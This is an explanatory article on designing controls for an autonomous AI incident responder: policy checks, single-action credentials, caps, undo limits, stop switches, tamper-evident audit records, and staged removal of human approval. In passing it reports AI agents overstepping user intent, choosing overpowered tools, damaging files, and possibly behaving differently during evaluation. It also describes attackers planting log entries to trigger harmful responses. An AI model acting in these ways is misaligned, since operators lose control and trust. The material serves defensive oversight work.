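In 18 trials of a simulated ransomware attack with three models, the only available action was a network block. In 13 trials, the agent blocked the attacker's server 26 to 76 seconds after receiving its prompt, which kept the attack to one machine. In one trial, the agent reported that it couldn't confirm malware. In the other four, it produced no valid final report, so the software took no action. In each of these five trials, the attacker infected seven machines and stole four files.

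| Model | Attacks contained |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6 of 6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 5 of 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 6 |

In its one failure, Haiku wrote eight reports in the required format during its investigation but left the report out of its final answer. Ignoring the earlier reports was defensible, because an agent may have abandoned an earlier conclusion, but this strictness let the attack go ahead. An analyst should therefore be alerted at once when a report is refused.

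All 13 blocks hit the right target. Barbieri and colleagues confirmed this afterwards, because their software doesn't yet compare targets with the logs before acting. The comparison would catch an invented target but not an uninvolved one that appears in the same logs. For example, if the responder looks up the finance employee's laptop and finds the one returned last month, that laptop would pass the check because it is in the query results. A better rule would require evidence that the machine had used the account that night.

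### The policy check

The company writes such rules into the policy check. Bilal and colleagues argue that the division between low-risk and high-risk actions belongs there and not in the model's prompt. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) adds that the check must be deterministic. If the same request could pass one day and fail the next, nobody could verify afterwards that the software had applied the rules.

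A minimal version might look like this:

```
check(action, incident):
    rule = rules[action.type]
    if rule is missing:                      return REFUSE
    if action.target not in incident.seen:   return REFUSE
    if action.target in protected_list:      return ASK
    if action.cost_per_hour > rule.limit:    return ASK
    if not undo_tested(action):              return ASK
    return ALLOW, once, for this target, for 60 seconds
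```

ASK sends the request to the analyst on duty. Suppose the company has rules for isolating machines, disabling accounts, creating cloud machines for up to $100 an hour, and holding payments. The 02:10 actions then come out as follows:

| Proposed action | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate the laptop | ASK | The company hasn't tested release on laptops that send all their traffic through the VPN |
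| Disable the account | ALLOW | It's an ordinary account, and staff can re-enable it |
| Copy the disk to a new machine | ALLOW | The machine costs 20 cents an hour, and staff can delete it |
| Add 20 servers at $30 an hour each | ASK | $600 an hour is over the limit |
| Hold the supplier payment | ALLOW | The finance department can release it before the cut-off |

If the responder tried to change the supplier's bank details, the first test would refuse it because no rule covers that action.

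The code doesn't test whether the diagnosis is right, so the results are the same whether a thief or the employee is logged in. In the hotel case, the employee still loses the account but keeps the laptop unless the analyst agrees to isolate it, and the company doesn't rent 20 servers unless someone agrees.

### Estimating the blast radius beforehand

Fixed rules are crude, because restarting one service may affect nobody and restarting another may stop the whole website. Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, rehearse each action in a simulated copy of the system first. Their agent repairs online services and picks from a closed list of five repairs. The simulation estimates the blast radius of action $a$ as

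$$B(a) = \sum_s w(s)\, p(s \mid a)$$

The sum covers services up to three connections away from the target. The weight $w(s)$ reflects a service's traffic, and $p(s \mid a)$ is the fraction of the simulated period during which the action leaves that service badly slowed or failing. A second formula combines this with how easily staff can undo the action, $r(a)$, on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$RC(a) = 1 - \frac{B(a)}{B_{\max}}\,(1 - r(a))$$

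$B_{\max}$ is the largest blast radius among the candidate actions. The software runs the action if $RC$ is at least 0.6 and otherwise sends it to a person.

| Design | Services recovered | Healthy services harmed | Actions sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model acts directly | 64.0% of trials | 25.6% | 0% |
| Closed list only | 78.0% of trials | 14.2% | 0% |
| Closed list, simulation and threshold | 87.4% of trials | 5.2% | 35% |

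The closed list alone removed a bit less than half of the damage. The full design did much better and took only about eight seconds longer per action. However, it sent 35% of actions to people, while the other designs had no human help. The experiment covered five kinds of fault in one demonstration application, with no attacker.

The second formula compares each action only with the other candidates, so it also needs an absolute limit. For example, suppose the worst candidate would disrupt the entire company and another would cause 30% as much disruption. Even if the second action were irreversible, it would score $1 - 0.3 \times 1 = 0.7$ and run automatically. Cai and colleagues also acknowledge that an action that looks safe in the simulation can still run and affect the wrong service.

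### SENTINEL-RL's three tiers

*SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) sorts actions into tiers by how much harm they could do. The system runs tier-one actions, which only gather information, by itself. It also runs tier-two actions, reversible ones such as quarantining a mailbox, once a second language model has checked the evidence. Tier-three actions, such as disconnecting a machine, need a person's approval.

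One passage describes the tiers this way, but another requires human sign-off for any configuration change, which would leave tier two with no containment it could carry out alone. It is therefore unclear what tier two can do without approval, and the design's autonomy depends on that tier.

A trained policy, not the language model, chooses what to investigate and when to give a verdict. On eight days of login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, its precision was 0.91 and its recall 0.87, so about one in 11 of its attack verdicts was wrong and it missed 13% of the attack events. The median time from the first warning sign to a written recommendation was 6.3 seconds. An investigation starts only when one machine makes more than 25 logins within ten seconds, so a single stolen session wouldn't start one.

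The design also includes a simulated network for rehearsing containment, a reversal script for every action and a stop switch, but Vallabhaneni and colleagues report no tests of these. PocketAgents contained simulated attacks but was never tested during a period when nothing was wrong, so neither study provides a false containment rate.

### Credentials for one action

A responder with a permanent administrator login could bypass the policy check by sending requests directly. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) therefore describes a design in which the responder has no permanent permission to change anything. A separate program, the broker, takes a signed description of one action and obtains a short-lived credential that covers only that action.

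The broker still has to identify the agent. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) separates identity from authority. The agent keeps a lasting credential that proves its identity, but receives permission to act only after software has evaluated the specific request.

Agents don't reliably limit themselves. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios, in which six chose a more powerful tool than necessary over 30% of the time. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that no agent, however capable, can misuse a credential that doesn't exist. That is true, but the PocketOS agent used a token that was already stored in a file. Short-lived credentials would have helped there only if the company had also removed its permanent ones.

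Approvals can go out of date too. An analyst might approve the laptop's isolation at 02:12 and withdraw the approval a minute later, after the employee rings. The request may already be in a queue, and a check on the laptop wouldn't catch the withdrawal because nothing on the laptop has changed. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories about related faults in three agent products. In 12, the agent did something the approval didn't cover, and in the other five, the approval remained in effect after the facts behind it changed.

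Santos-Grueiro proposes that the system making a change should check the approval in the same step as the change and use it up, so that it can't be reused. In a test with coding agents, an ordinary service carried out all 12 changes whose approval the owner had withdrawn, while one with this check carried out none. In separate timing tests, the check typically took less than a millisecond.

### Caps on repetition

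All these layers could still allow the same mistaken isolation 5,000 times. Security Boulevard suggests limiting which assets an agent may touch, how many actions it may take per hour and how long a quarantine lasts. Koutidis and colleagues' system limits the number of actions per cycle and has a waiting period before the same rule can act on the same target again. The waiting period would probably have reduced the number of requests the system made to block one attacker, which was 36.

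If a responder mistakes a new remote-support tool for an attack from midnight to 8 a.m., a cap of ten isolations an hour means it isolates 80 laptops instead of 5,000. The same cap would be far too low in a real ransomware outbreak, because isolating 200 infected machines would take 20 hours. The responder should therefore alert someone who can raise the cap when it is reached. An attacker might also use up the cap with decoys, so it makes sense to keep a separate one for important servers.

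A count alone also doesn't show who loses access. A small company could require the responder to always leave at least two administrators with working accounts. Defender didn't do so in Enriquez's test.

The counter has to cover every copy of the responder. If two copies each read "nine of ten used" and go ahead, the total reaches 11. The software can avoid this by checking and raising the counter in one indivisible step. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends nesting limits inside one another, so that a cloud provider's quota, for example, still applies if the company's own counter fails.

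### Execution and verification

A request can succeed even if the reply never arrives. If the program then tries again, blocking an address a second time changes nothing, but starting a machine a second time produces two machines, and a second payment may be impossible to recover. The program should give each request a unique identifier that the provider can recognise, or check the current state before repeating it.

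The program can best verify an action by checking a source other than the system that accepted the request. After disabling the account, it could check that both the office and cloud directories refuse a login. It should also check the services that depend on the target. In the study by Cai and colleagues, failed health checks triggered an undo, which worked 90% of the time with the full design and 55% when the model acted directly.

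### What undo can restore

*Revisable by Design* (2026) defines undo formally. An action $a$ has a true inverse $a^{-1}$ if doing one after the other leaves the world as it was:

$$\text{exec}(a^{-1}) \circ \text{exec}(a) \equiv \text{id}$$

Here $\text{id}$ means no net change. Some actions have no inverse, but a compensating step can bring about an acceptable result. Others have neither, or only at a prohibitive cost. Applied to a responder's actions, the division looks roughly like this:

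| What undo can do | Response action | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| True inverse | Block an address | Remove the block |
| True inverse | Disable an account | Enable it |
| True inverse | Hold a payment | Release it before the cut-off |
| Compensating step | Start a cloud machine | Delete it and pay for the hours used |
| Compensating step | Delete an access key | Issue a new one and update the programs that need it |
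| Compensating step | Pay by card | Ask for a refund |
| Neither | Kill a program with unsaved work | None |
| Neither | Make a disk copy public | Withdraw it, though strangers may have it |
| Neither | Send stablecoins to a thief | None, unless the thief returns them |

Exactly reversing a containment action restores the original setting, but not the working hours an employee lost in the meantime. Sources disagree about how much that matters. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) classifies changes to access or availability as "hard to recover" and suggests asking a person each time. Security Boulevard considers quarantining a single machine often safe to automate if the quarantine expires by itself. The second view seems reasonable for a laptop once the company has tested the release, but when hundreds of people use a server, the lost hours may be most of the damage.

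Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever made the change must be able to write that state back without help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. An audit log can meet only the first condition.

Their experiments also show that a successful undo can destroy legitimate work done after the agent's change. They let an agent edit a file, made a further legitimate edit, and then restored the saved copy. This erased the later edit in all eight cases. A method that merged the versions kept the later edit when the two edits were in different paragraphs, and left the decision to a person when they were on the same line.

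Reversing a responder's action can be unsafe if circumstances have changed since. Suppose the responder disables an employee's account one night, and the employee resigns the next morning, so the personnel department leaves the account disabled. If an analyst later reverses everything the responder did that night, the company reopens a former employee's account. Before reversing an action, an undo program should check whether the target, or the reasons for its present state, have changed since the action.

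Software engineers often handle a chain of actions with the saga pattern, which pairs every step with a compensating step meant to undo it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) adopts this pattern for agents, but notes that one agent's rollback may conflict with what other agents have done since. *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveyed 435 works and found a rollback mechanism in only 27, and fewer still could reverse an outside effect such as a payment.

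*Task-State Governance* (2026) proposes a rollback screen that marks the effects it can't reverse. An analyst who had only an "undo all" button might assume it had restored the supplier's payment as well as the laptop.

### A stop switch outside the responder's reach

Staff need a way to halt the responder when it's wrong, but the responder could accidentally cut off their access to it. If the stop button requires the company's normal login, a responder that disables administrators' accounts also locks out the people who could press it. Isolating the management server or blocking the office's IP address would have the same effect.

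A related experiment in *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026) shows the danger of a shared point of failure. One system kept the agent and its recovery records in a single process, and when that process failed, the system lost every affected session. Vallabhaneni and colleagues say their stop switch returns their system to basic rule-based monitoring in under a minute, but they do not say where the switch runs or which accounts can use it.

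A safer switch would run in a separate cloud account that the responder's role can't change, with its own logins and a network route the responder can't block. It should cut off the responder's authority, because a busy model may not read a message telling it to stop. If the responder gets its credentials from a broker, staff can stop the broker from issuing them.

How quickly a responder stops after it is denied new credentials depends on the credentials it already holds. A responder that isolates one machine a second could isolate up to 900 more with a credential that lasts 15 minutes, or up to 60 more with one that lasts a minute, unless a cap stops it first. With single-use credentials, only requests already sent would go through.

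Stopping the responder doesn't release the laptops it has isolated, so the tools for undoing its actions must work without it. The ordinary playbooks must also keep running so that a stop doesn't leave the company undefended. Attackers may want to use the stop switch too, so each use should alert several people. The company should test the switch at night, with the usual administrators' accounts actually disabled.

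### Records that can reconstruct a decision

When a responder disables an account, someone has to find out why afterward. A list of the commands it ran would show what happened, but not which log entry led to the decision or what information the model had lost by then. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, by Deep Shah and Nehal Kathrotia of Google, proposes creating a record every time information moves: when the agent reads a log, shortens its notes, saves a memory, acts or rolls back. Ordinary software would write these records because a model's own account of its reasons isn't reliable evidence.

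Each record has six groups of fields. For the disabled account they could contain the following:

| Group of fields | Example from 02:10 |
|---|---|
| Type of step, time, session and link to the previous record | An action at 02:12:07, following the policy check |
| Who acted, under what authority | The responder, under the rule for ordinary accounts, first use |
| What went in, with its source and trust level | The login alert, and the laptop's location as reported by its security software |
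| What came out | A request to disable one account |
| Checks, their results and any standing restrictions | Policy check: ALLOW; no payroll changes at month-end |
| Saved states needed for a rollback | The account's earlier settings and the state of the agent's session |

The company should also record the versions of the model and the rules. An investigator who has the exact inputs and rules can rerun the policy check and get the same answer, which isn't generally possible with the model.

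Records of when a responder's notes were shortened are easy to overlook. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which automatic summaries kept on average only 17% of the restrictions users had set. If the responder learned early on that the laptop was running the month-end accounts and a summary dropped this fact, the record shows where it was lost. Counting how often each approval is used also matters, because an agent that retries or restarts may act on the same approval several times. Shah and Kathrotia therefore keep approvals and counts outside the model's prompt, in a store the agent can't modify.

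To reveal tampering, each record includes a hash, a short digital fingerprint, that depends on the record before it:

$$h_i = H(r_i \,\|\, h_{i-1})$$

Here $r_i$ is the content of record $i$, $H$ is the hash function, and $\|$ means concatenation. If someone changes an old record, its hash no longer matches and every later link breaks. An operator who can rewrite the whole store could recalculate the chain, so the company should regularly copy the latest hash outside the store.

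Shah and Kathrotia tested the records on 240 simulated runs, half of them with a deliberate fault. In the table, "Fault located" means that the records showed the exact step where the fault began.

| Records kept | Faulty runs detected | False alarms | Fault located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| A standard tracing format | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Full records | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

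Removing the fields that linked each output to its inputs reduced the share of faults located from 98.3% to 48.3%. The 98.3% figure is partly due to the test, which used the kinds of faults that the records were designed to capture, whereas real incidents will include other kinds.

The records average 524 bytes, so a run with 1,000 steps needs about half a megabyte, and writing each record typically takes less than a tenth of a millisecond. The original logs take far more space and contain personal data, so the company has to restrict who can read them. It still has to keep them, because investigators can use a hash to check that a log entry hasn't changed, but not to recover what the entry said. If the company deletes its logs after 30 days, an investigator who arrives on day 40 can verify the chain but can't learn why the responder disabled the account.

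## When human approval can be removed

Even with all these controls, the company has to decide whether the responder needs an analyst's approval to disable the finance employee's account. Waiting gives a thief more time, but acting at once may lock out an employee who is only working late.

### The dispute over full autonomy

Critics of human approval say people are too slow or too few. IT Brew's *Will humans always be in the loop?* (2026) reports from a security conference in March, where Francis deSouza, Google Cloud's chief operating officer, called a human in the loop "just too slow when you have an agentic attack". Emma Smith, Vodafone's security chief, said having a human in the loop was not a long-term solution for operations at scale. PayPal's security chief, Shaun Khalfan, said his company had already stopped relying on people in "some high-confidence use cases".

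Many of these critics sell the alternative to human approval. Google Cloud sells security products. Dov Yoran says in CRN's *Automating More Security Decisions Key To Keeping Up With AI Attacks* that people can't keep up with machine-powered attacks, and he runs a start-up that sells AI for investigations. In *Autonomous AI Defense*, Aubley (2026) urges companies to take AI "off the leash", and his company, Sevii, sells autonomous response. He would still have staff approve isolating, restarting or patching high-value systems.

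Others argue that a SOC without people will never exist. Forrester's *The “Autonomous SOC” Is A Pipe Dream* argues that software works within limits its makers set, while attackers look for ways to break the rules. Gartner's *SOC automation challenges and the reality of AI integration* (2025) calls full autonomy impossible because of emerging threats and the need for human oversight. Chuvakin, in *A Brief Guide for Dealing with ‘Humanless SOC’ Idiots*, which he describes as a rant, calls believers in an unstaffed SOC delusional. In an interview with Cybersecurity Dive, however, he lists autonomous response to intrusions as risky but plausible. Forrester and Gartner also have a commercial interest, since they sell advice to the people who run SOCs.

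These are good reasons to keep people in a SOC, but they don't show that a person has to approve the isolation of each laptop. Many people on both sides would decide action by action whether approval is needed. Kaspersky's *Is it possible to build a fully autonomous SOC?* treats full autonomy as something to move toward rather than reach. It proposes automating low-risk work and requiring approval for any action with a large blast radius, but acknowledges that approval removes the speed advantage vendors advertise.

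Six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, none of which has a product to sell, take a similar view. Their joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), says that agents shouldn't take high-impact actions without prior approval, and that the system's designers or operators, never the agent, must decide which actions need approval. It also advises using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which on a strict reading would rule out most containment.

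Approval can be removed without using AI. Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, writes in MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) that some alerts, such as those for programs stealing passwords from a machine's memory, are rarely false. He would have ordinary security software immediately isolate the machine and lock the stolen credentials. He also points out that defenders have to complete every step up to containment within the average breakout time of 29 minutes. In many companies, other departments discuss the response after the SOC has declared an incident, which can take days, so removing an analyst's approval saves little time there.

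### How many wrong actions reviewers stop

Approval only helps if reviewers reject wrong actions. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of its requests for permission to run commands, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93%.

A high acceptance rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of commands if 3% were bad. Anthropic therefore tested this more directly with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

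An automatic classifier, which Anthropic was about to make the default, blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic had an interest in that comparison. The testers also had little to lose because they weren't working on their own projects, which may explain why so few refused but doesn't easily explain why refusals became rarer in longer sessions.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. People who judged every action separately stopped about 60% of those seven, while people who set standing rules in advance stopped only about 40%. Those who set rules mostly chose "ask me", and then approved much of what the agent asked to do.

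The gap between 14% and 60% probably has several causes. Yan's participants saw only 18 requests, each described in plain language. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review had contributed to the damage in 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

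Fatigue can also weaken human review. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and skipping the review under time pressure. Careful reviewers can also disagree. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), people who labelled 125 agent actions as risky or safe agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.52 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

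SOC analysts may be better reviewers than the people tested in experiments on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion if the correction took extra effort. But *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of this bias when experts did tasks from their own work. Training may also help. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a sample from the US military academy at West Point had about 60% lower odds of following wrong AI advice on an easy task than the general public.

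*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) offers some evidence from a working SOC, where an AI companion drafted verdicts for analysts. They disagreed outright on seven tickets, all of which the companion called malicious and the analysts closed as benign. One was a clear AI error, in which the companion reported malware on a machine because the alert's reference notes mentioned that malware as an example. The analysts evidently didn't accept every verdict, but the disagreements can't show how many wrong ones they accepted.

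A company therefore has to measure how well its own reviewers catch mistakes. It can occasionally insert a wrong proposal that the software will never carry out, as Anthropic did. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests tracking whether reviewers disagree with the agent less over time, rotating them between tasks, and having them regularly work without AI. Otherwise, they may lose the skill they need to judge the agent's proposals.

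A second AI could also replace the human reviewer, but it may misjudge what has been authorised. In an earlier test, Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped. It usually recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. An unprompted responder has no user request, so a classifier could check its actions only against the company's standing rules. Anthropic advises against replacing careful human review with the classifier on high-stakes infrastructure.

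### Prior approval, a veto window or later review

The timing of a review determines what it can prevent:

| Type of review | Delay | If nobody responds | Wrong actions stopped beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | Until a reviewer answers | Nothing happens | Those the reviewer recognises |
| Veto window | The length of the window | The action goes ahead | Those a reviewer sees in time and recognises |
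| Later review | None | The action stands | None, but staff can shorten the harm |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that an agent pause if nobody answers its request for approval. That is the right rule for deleting a server, but an agent should be able to end a stolen session without waiting for an answer.

A veto window limits the delay but gives less protection than requiring approval. If analysts see half of the announcements in time and recognise 60% of the wrong actions among them, they stop only 30% of all wrong actions. With nobody on shift, a veto window is worse than acting at once, because it delays the response without adding protection.

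Reviewing an action afterwards is suitable only if the action can be reversed. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes asking after an irreversible action as notification rather than control. Even a reversible action, such as isolating a laptop, needs a deadline for review. An employee whose laptop is wrongly isolated after 02:00 loses less than half an hour if an analyst reviews the case at 02:30, but the rest of the night if the review waits until 08:00.

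A company can also combine them. In an interview with PCQuest, Aaron Bugal of Sophos, which sells managed security services, describes taking a reversible precaution before the investigation is finished, such as preventing a user from opening more sessions. At 02:10 the responder could end the account's sessions immediately, then ask an analyst whether to disable the account. If there really is a thief, the analyst's delay would then do much less harm.

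### A threshold for acting at once

The choice between acting at once and waiting for approval depends on four quantities:

- $p$ is the probability that the attack is real and that the action is right for it.
- $D$ is the extra loss from waiting if the attack is real.
- $C$ is the cost of a wrong action.
- $h$ is the share of wrong actions a reviewer would stop.

If the responder acts at once, the expected cost is that of a wrong action:

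$$(1-p)\,C$$

If it waits, the company loses $D$ when the attack is real, and still pays for the wrong actions that the reviewer lets through:

$$pD + (1-p)(1-h)\,C$$

Acting at once is therefore better when $pD > (1-p)hC$, which means when

$$p > \frac{hC}{hC + D}$$

The table applies this to three actions, using illustrative costs and a $50,000 loss from waiting. The last two columns use the shares that Yan's participants and Anthropic's testers stopped.

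| Action | Cost if wrong | Threshold, perfect reviewer | Reviewer stops 60% | Reviewer stops 13.6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a laptop | $500 | 1.0% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Disable a payroll system's account | $20,000 | 28.6% | 19.4% | 5.2% |
| Shut down company-wide sign-in | $2 million | 97.6% | 96.0% | 84.5% |

The low threshold for isolating a laptop supports Hutchins's advice to isolate first and investigate later. In the earlier example where only 9% of flags were real, isolating every flagged machine would cost about $50,000 for the 100 healthy ones and save about $495,000 on the ten compromised ones. But the responder would have to be almost certain before shutting down sign-in.

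A worse reviewer lowers the threshold because waiting for someone who stops very little has almost no benefit. It doesn't follow that the action is worth taking. If $L$ is the total loss that the action would prevent, acting is better than doing nothing only when

$$p > \frac{C}{C + L}$$

If shutting down sign-in would prevent a loss of $200,000, the responder should be at least 91% certain before doing so, even though the careless reviewer's column gives 84.5%. With a perfect reviewer, the first threshold is always at least as strict as the second, because the loss from waiting can't exceed the total loss.

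The loss from waiting also depends on the time of day. Suppose wrongly disabling a manager's account costs $5,000. During the day an analyst answers within two minutes, so waiting might cost $2,000, and the threshold with a perfect reviewer is 71%. At night waiting might cost $50,000, which lowers the threshold to 9%. But if nobody can re-enable the account until morning, the mistake might cost $30,000 instead of $5,000, which raises the night threshold to 37.5%.

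### How the threshold fails

The formula assumes that the company knows $p$. As AgentSOC's scores showed, a model's stated confidence may not be a probability. To estimate $p$, the company has to check how often the responder was right in past cases where it reported, for example, 95% confidence.

An inaccurate $p$ matters little for a laptop, since the decision is the same whether $p$ is 5% or 50%, but it matters a great deal for company-wide sign-in. If the responder is 98% confident but the true probability is 90%, acting at once costs on average $155,000 more than waiting for a perfect reviewer.

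The formula also leaves out the reviewer's time and assumes that a reviewer never rejects a correct action, both of which make waiting for approval look better than it is. Its assumption that each decision is separate is more dangerous.

Suppose the new remote-support tool raises the same false alert on 5,000 laptops. If the responder applies the formula to each alert, it compares $500 with $50,000 and isolates every laptop. This implies a total loss from waiting of $250 million, which is implausible because one analyst's check could settle all 5,000 alerts. If waiting costs $50,000 once and the wrong isolations cost $2.5 million together, the threshold rises from 1% to 98%. In a real outbreak on 5,000 machines, waiting would cost far more than $50,000, so the right threshold is probably somewhere in between. Requiring human approval for isolations beyond a set number handles this problem.

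*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula for how many actions to review that accounts for repeated errors. The expected harm from each unreviewed action rises with the share of actions left unreviewed, because errors spread from one action to the next. With the paper's example numbers, the cheapest choice is to review about a fifth of all actions if the basic harm per action is a third of the cost of a review, and nearly all of them if it is 80% of that cost. These shares depend on how fast errors spread, which a company would have to estimate.

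Attackers can also make the formula give the wrong answer. They can plant evidence that makes a false alert look almost certain, so that the responder acts on it. They can also provoke a harmful response with a real attack, as Enriquez did. In that case $p$ is 1 and the term containing $C$ disappears, so the formula favors acting at once however much damage the response does. The formula counts only the harm from wrong actions, but containing a real attack can still shut down a company. Limits such as the minimum number of working administrator accounts therefore have to apply at any level of confidence.

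### One action type at a time

A company can collect the numbers it needs in stages. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends relaxing approval only as an agent proves reliable. The six agencies also recommend phased deployment. For a responder, this would mean three stages for each type of action.

In **shadow mode**, the responder works on live alerts and records what it would have done, to which target and with what confidence, but changes nothing. Analysts handle the incident as usual. Randall Degges of the software company Snyk told IT Brew that companies should log an AI's decisions and have a person say whether they would have decided the same way. He said people feel confident about leaving the loop as agreement approaches 100%.

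Analysts who see the responder's conclusion first may adopt it, so they should record their own decision beforehand. The analyst and the responder can also agree and both be wrong, so the company should judge each case by what investigators eventually found. A single percentage for the whole system would be misleading, because thousands of correctly closed alerts could hide a few wrong decisions about servers.

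The company also has to check the alerts on which the responder would have done nothing, because some may be real attacks. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) reports that models prompted in standard ways missed 40.4% of the attacks in its benchmark. A new design, in which a separate judge requires stronger evidence before closing an alert, reduced that to 3.1%. Its developers still recommend human review for high-impact decisions.

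In the approval stage, the responder carries out an action once an analyst agrees. This tests things that shadow mode can't, such as whether a laptop reconnects after it is released from isolation. The company can also measure the formula's other inputs: how long analysts take to answer, what each wrong isolation costs, and how many of the deliberately wrong proposals analysts catch.

An unsupervised responder acts without human approval, at first only on a narrow group of targets. It could sensibly start with ordinary laptops that have passed a release test, with a cap on the number per hour and an automatic expiry. Bugal considers the first 90 to 180 days especially important for reviewing an autonomous system's decisions.

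A good record on one action is weak evidence of how well an AI responder will handle another. Sophos closes more than half of its cases autonomously, according to Bugal, but closing a case requires a different judgement from isolating a machine. A company should also count disabling an ordinary employee's account separately from disabling an administrator's, because the consequences are so different.

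### How many clean cases are enough

Suppose the responder isolates $n$ machines, investigators check every case, and none of the isolations is wrong. If the true error rate is $\varepsilon$ and the cases are independent, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. The highest error rate that would still produce it at least 5% of the time is the solution of

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n = 0.05$$

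Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, this gives

$$\varepsilon \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 95% confidence, then, the error rate is below about $3/n$. A hundred clean isolations show only that fewer than about 3% are wrong. To claim that fewer than 0.1% are wrong, a company needs about 3,000 clean cases, and more if it finds any errors:

| Wrong isolations found | Cases needed to claim an error rate under 0.1% |
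|---|---|
| 0 | About 3,000 |
| 1 | About 4,700 |
| 2 | About 6,300 |

Only isolations count as cases here. A responder may close 3,000 alerts a day but isolate only three machines, so it would take almost three years to reach 3,000 cases.

Some actions don't need such a low error rate, and the evidence for them is easier to collect. Judged only by the threshold, isolating a laptop would be worthwhile even if most isolations were wrong, so a few dozen cases would be enough to show that it qualifies. The company may still want a lower rate to spare its employees and help desk. Shutting down sign-in needs an error rate below 2.4%, which takes about 120 cases without an error to show, and no company will shut down its sign-in that many times.

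The cases also have to be independent. If they come in groups of 20 with the same cause, and the responder gets each group entirely right or entirely wrong, 3,000 isolations provide only as much evidence as 150 independent ones. The upper limit on the error rate then rises from 0.1% to 2%.

### Rare events, updates and attackers

A clean record is evidence about the overall mix of cases that produced it, but weaker evidence about rare kinds of cases within that mix. Suppose one isolation in 1,000 happens in unusual circumstances, such as while the company is merging its network with another firm's. A record of 3,000 cases would include about three of these. Even if the responder handled all three correctly, its error rate in such circumstances could be as high as 63%.

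The record also applies only to the version of the responder that produced it. A newer model can be more likely to exceed a user's intentions, as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models were compared with GPT-5.5. If the vendor changes the model every two months, a responder that isolates three machines a day handles about 180 cases with each version. Even if it made no mistakes, those cases would show only that its error rate is below about 1.7%. Changing the responder's instructions, tools or telemetry sources can also make its earlier record inapplicable.

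Replaying old incidents on a new version is quicker and can reveal obvious deterioration. It works less well if the new version requests information that the old one didn't, because the stored incident may not include it.

Attackers do the most to weaken the evidence from past cases, because they don't choose cases at random. If they find a kind of case that the responder gets wrong, they can exploit it even after 3,000 cases without an error.

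The six agencies warn that agents based on language models may behave differently during evaluation. Shadow mode should therefore look the same to the responder as live operation, with the same tools and the same kinds of reply.

Drills fill some of these gaps because the company knows the right answer in advance and can choose rare cases. Hutchins recommends assuming that an attacker will get in, so the company gives its testers a workstation or an employee's login and practises stopping them before they reach what a real attacker would want. He warns that some testers try to win by any means, which prepares a company for unrealistic attacks.

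For a responder, the drills should include harmless events as well as attacks:

- an employee logs in from a hotel during the month-end accounts
- a new support tool appears on many laptops overnight
- a log entry contains a false explanation and a harmful repair
- a tester uses a few stolen accounts to try to get every administrator locked out
- an analyst has to release a laptop while their own account is disabled

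A failed drill reveals a definite weakness in the responder. After ten passes, the error rate could still be as high as about 26%, and the company chose those cases itself. Drills also can't measure how often the situation will arise, so the company needs both drills and its record of live cases.

### When to return an action to approval

The six agencies recommend reducing an agent's autonomy after failures and automatically restricting its permissions when it does something unexpected. In a simple version of this, Anthropic's coding agent goes back to asking the user if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in one session. A responder needs more conditions, and the policy check should apply them because a responder that has misjudged an incident may also misjudge its own reliability.

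| What happens | Response |
|---|---|
| The responder takes an action outside its authority | Return all its actions to approval and investigate |
| It wrongly contains an important server or an administrator | Return that type of action to approval after a single case |
| Wrong isolations exceed the rate the company accepted | Return isolation to approval |
| The hourly cap is reached | Require approval for further actions of that type |
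| The vendor changes the model, or the company changes the instructions or tools | Go back to shadow mode, then repeat the later stages |
| A source of telemetry fails or shows signs of tampering | Require approval for actions that depend on it |
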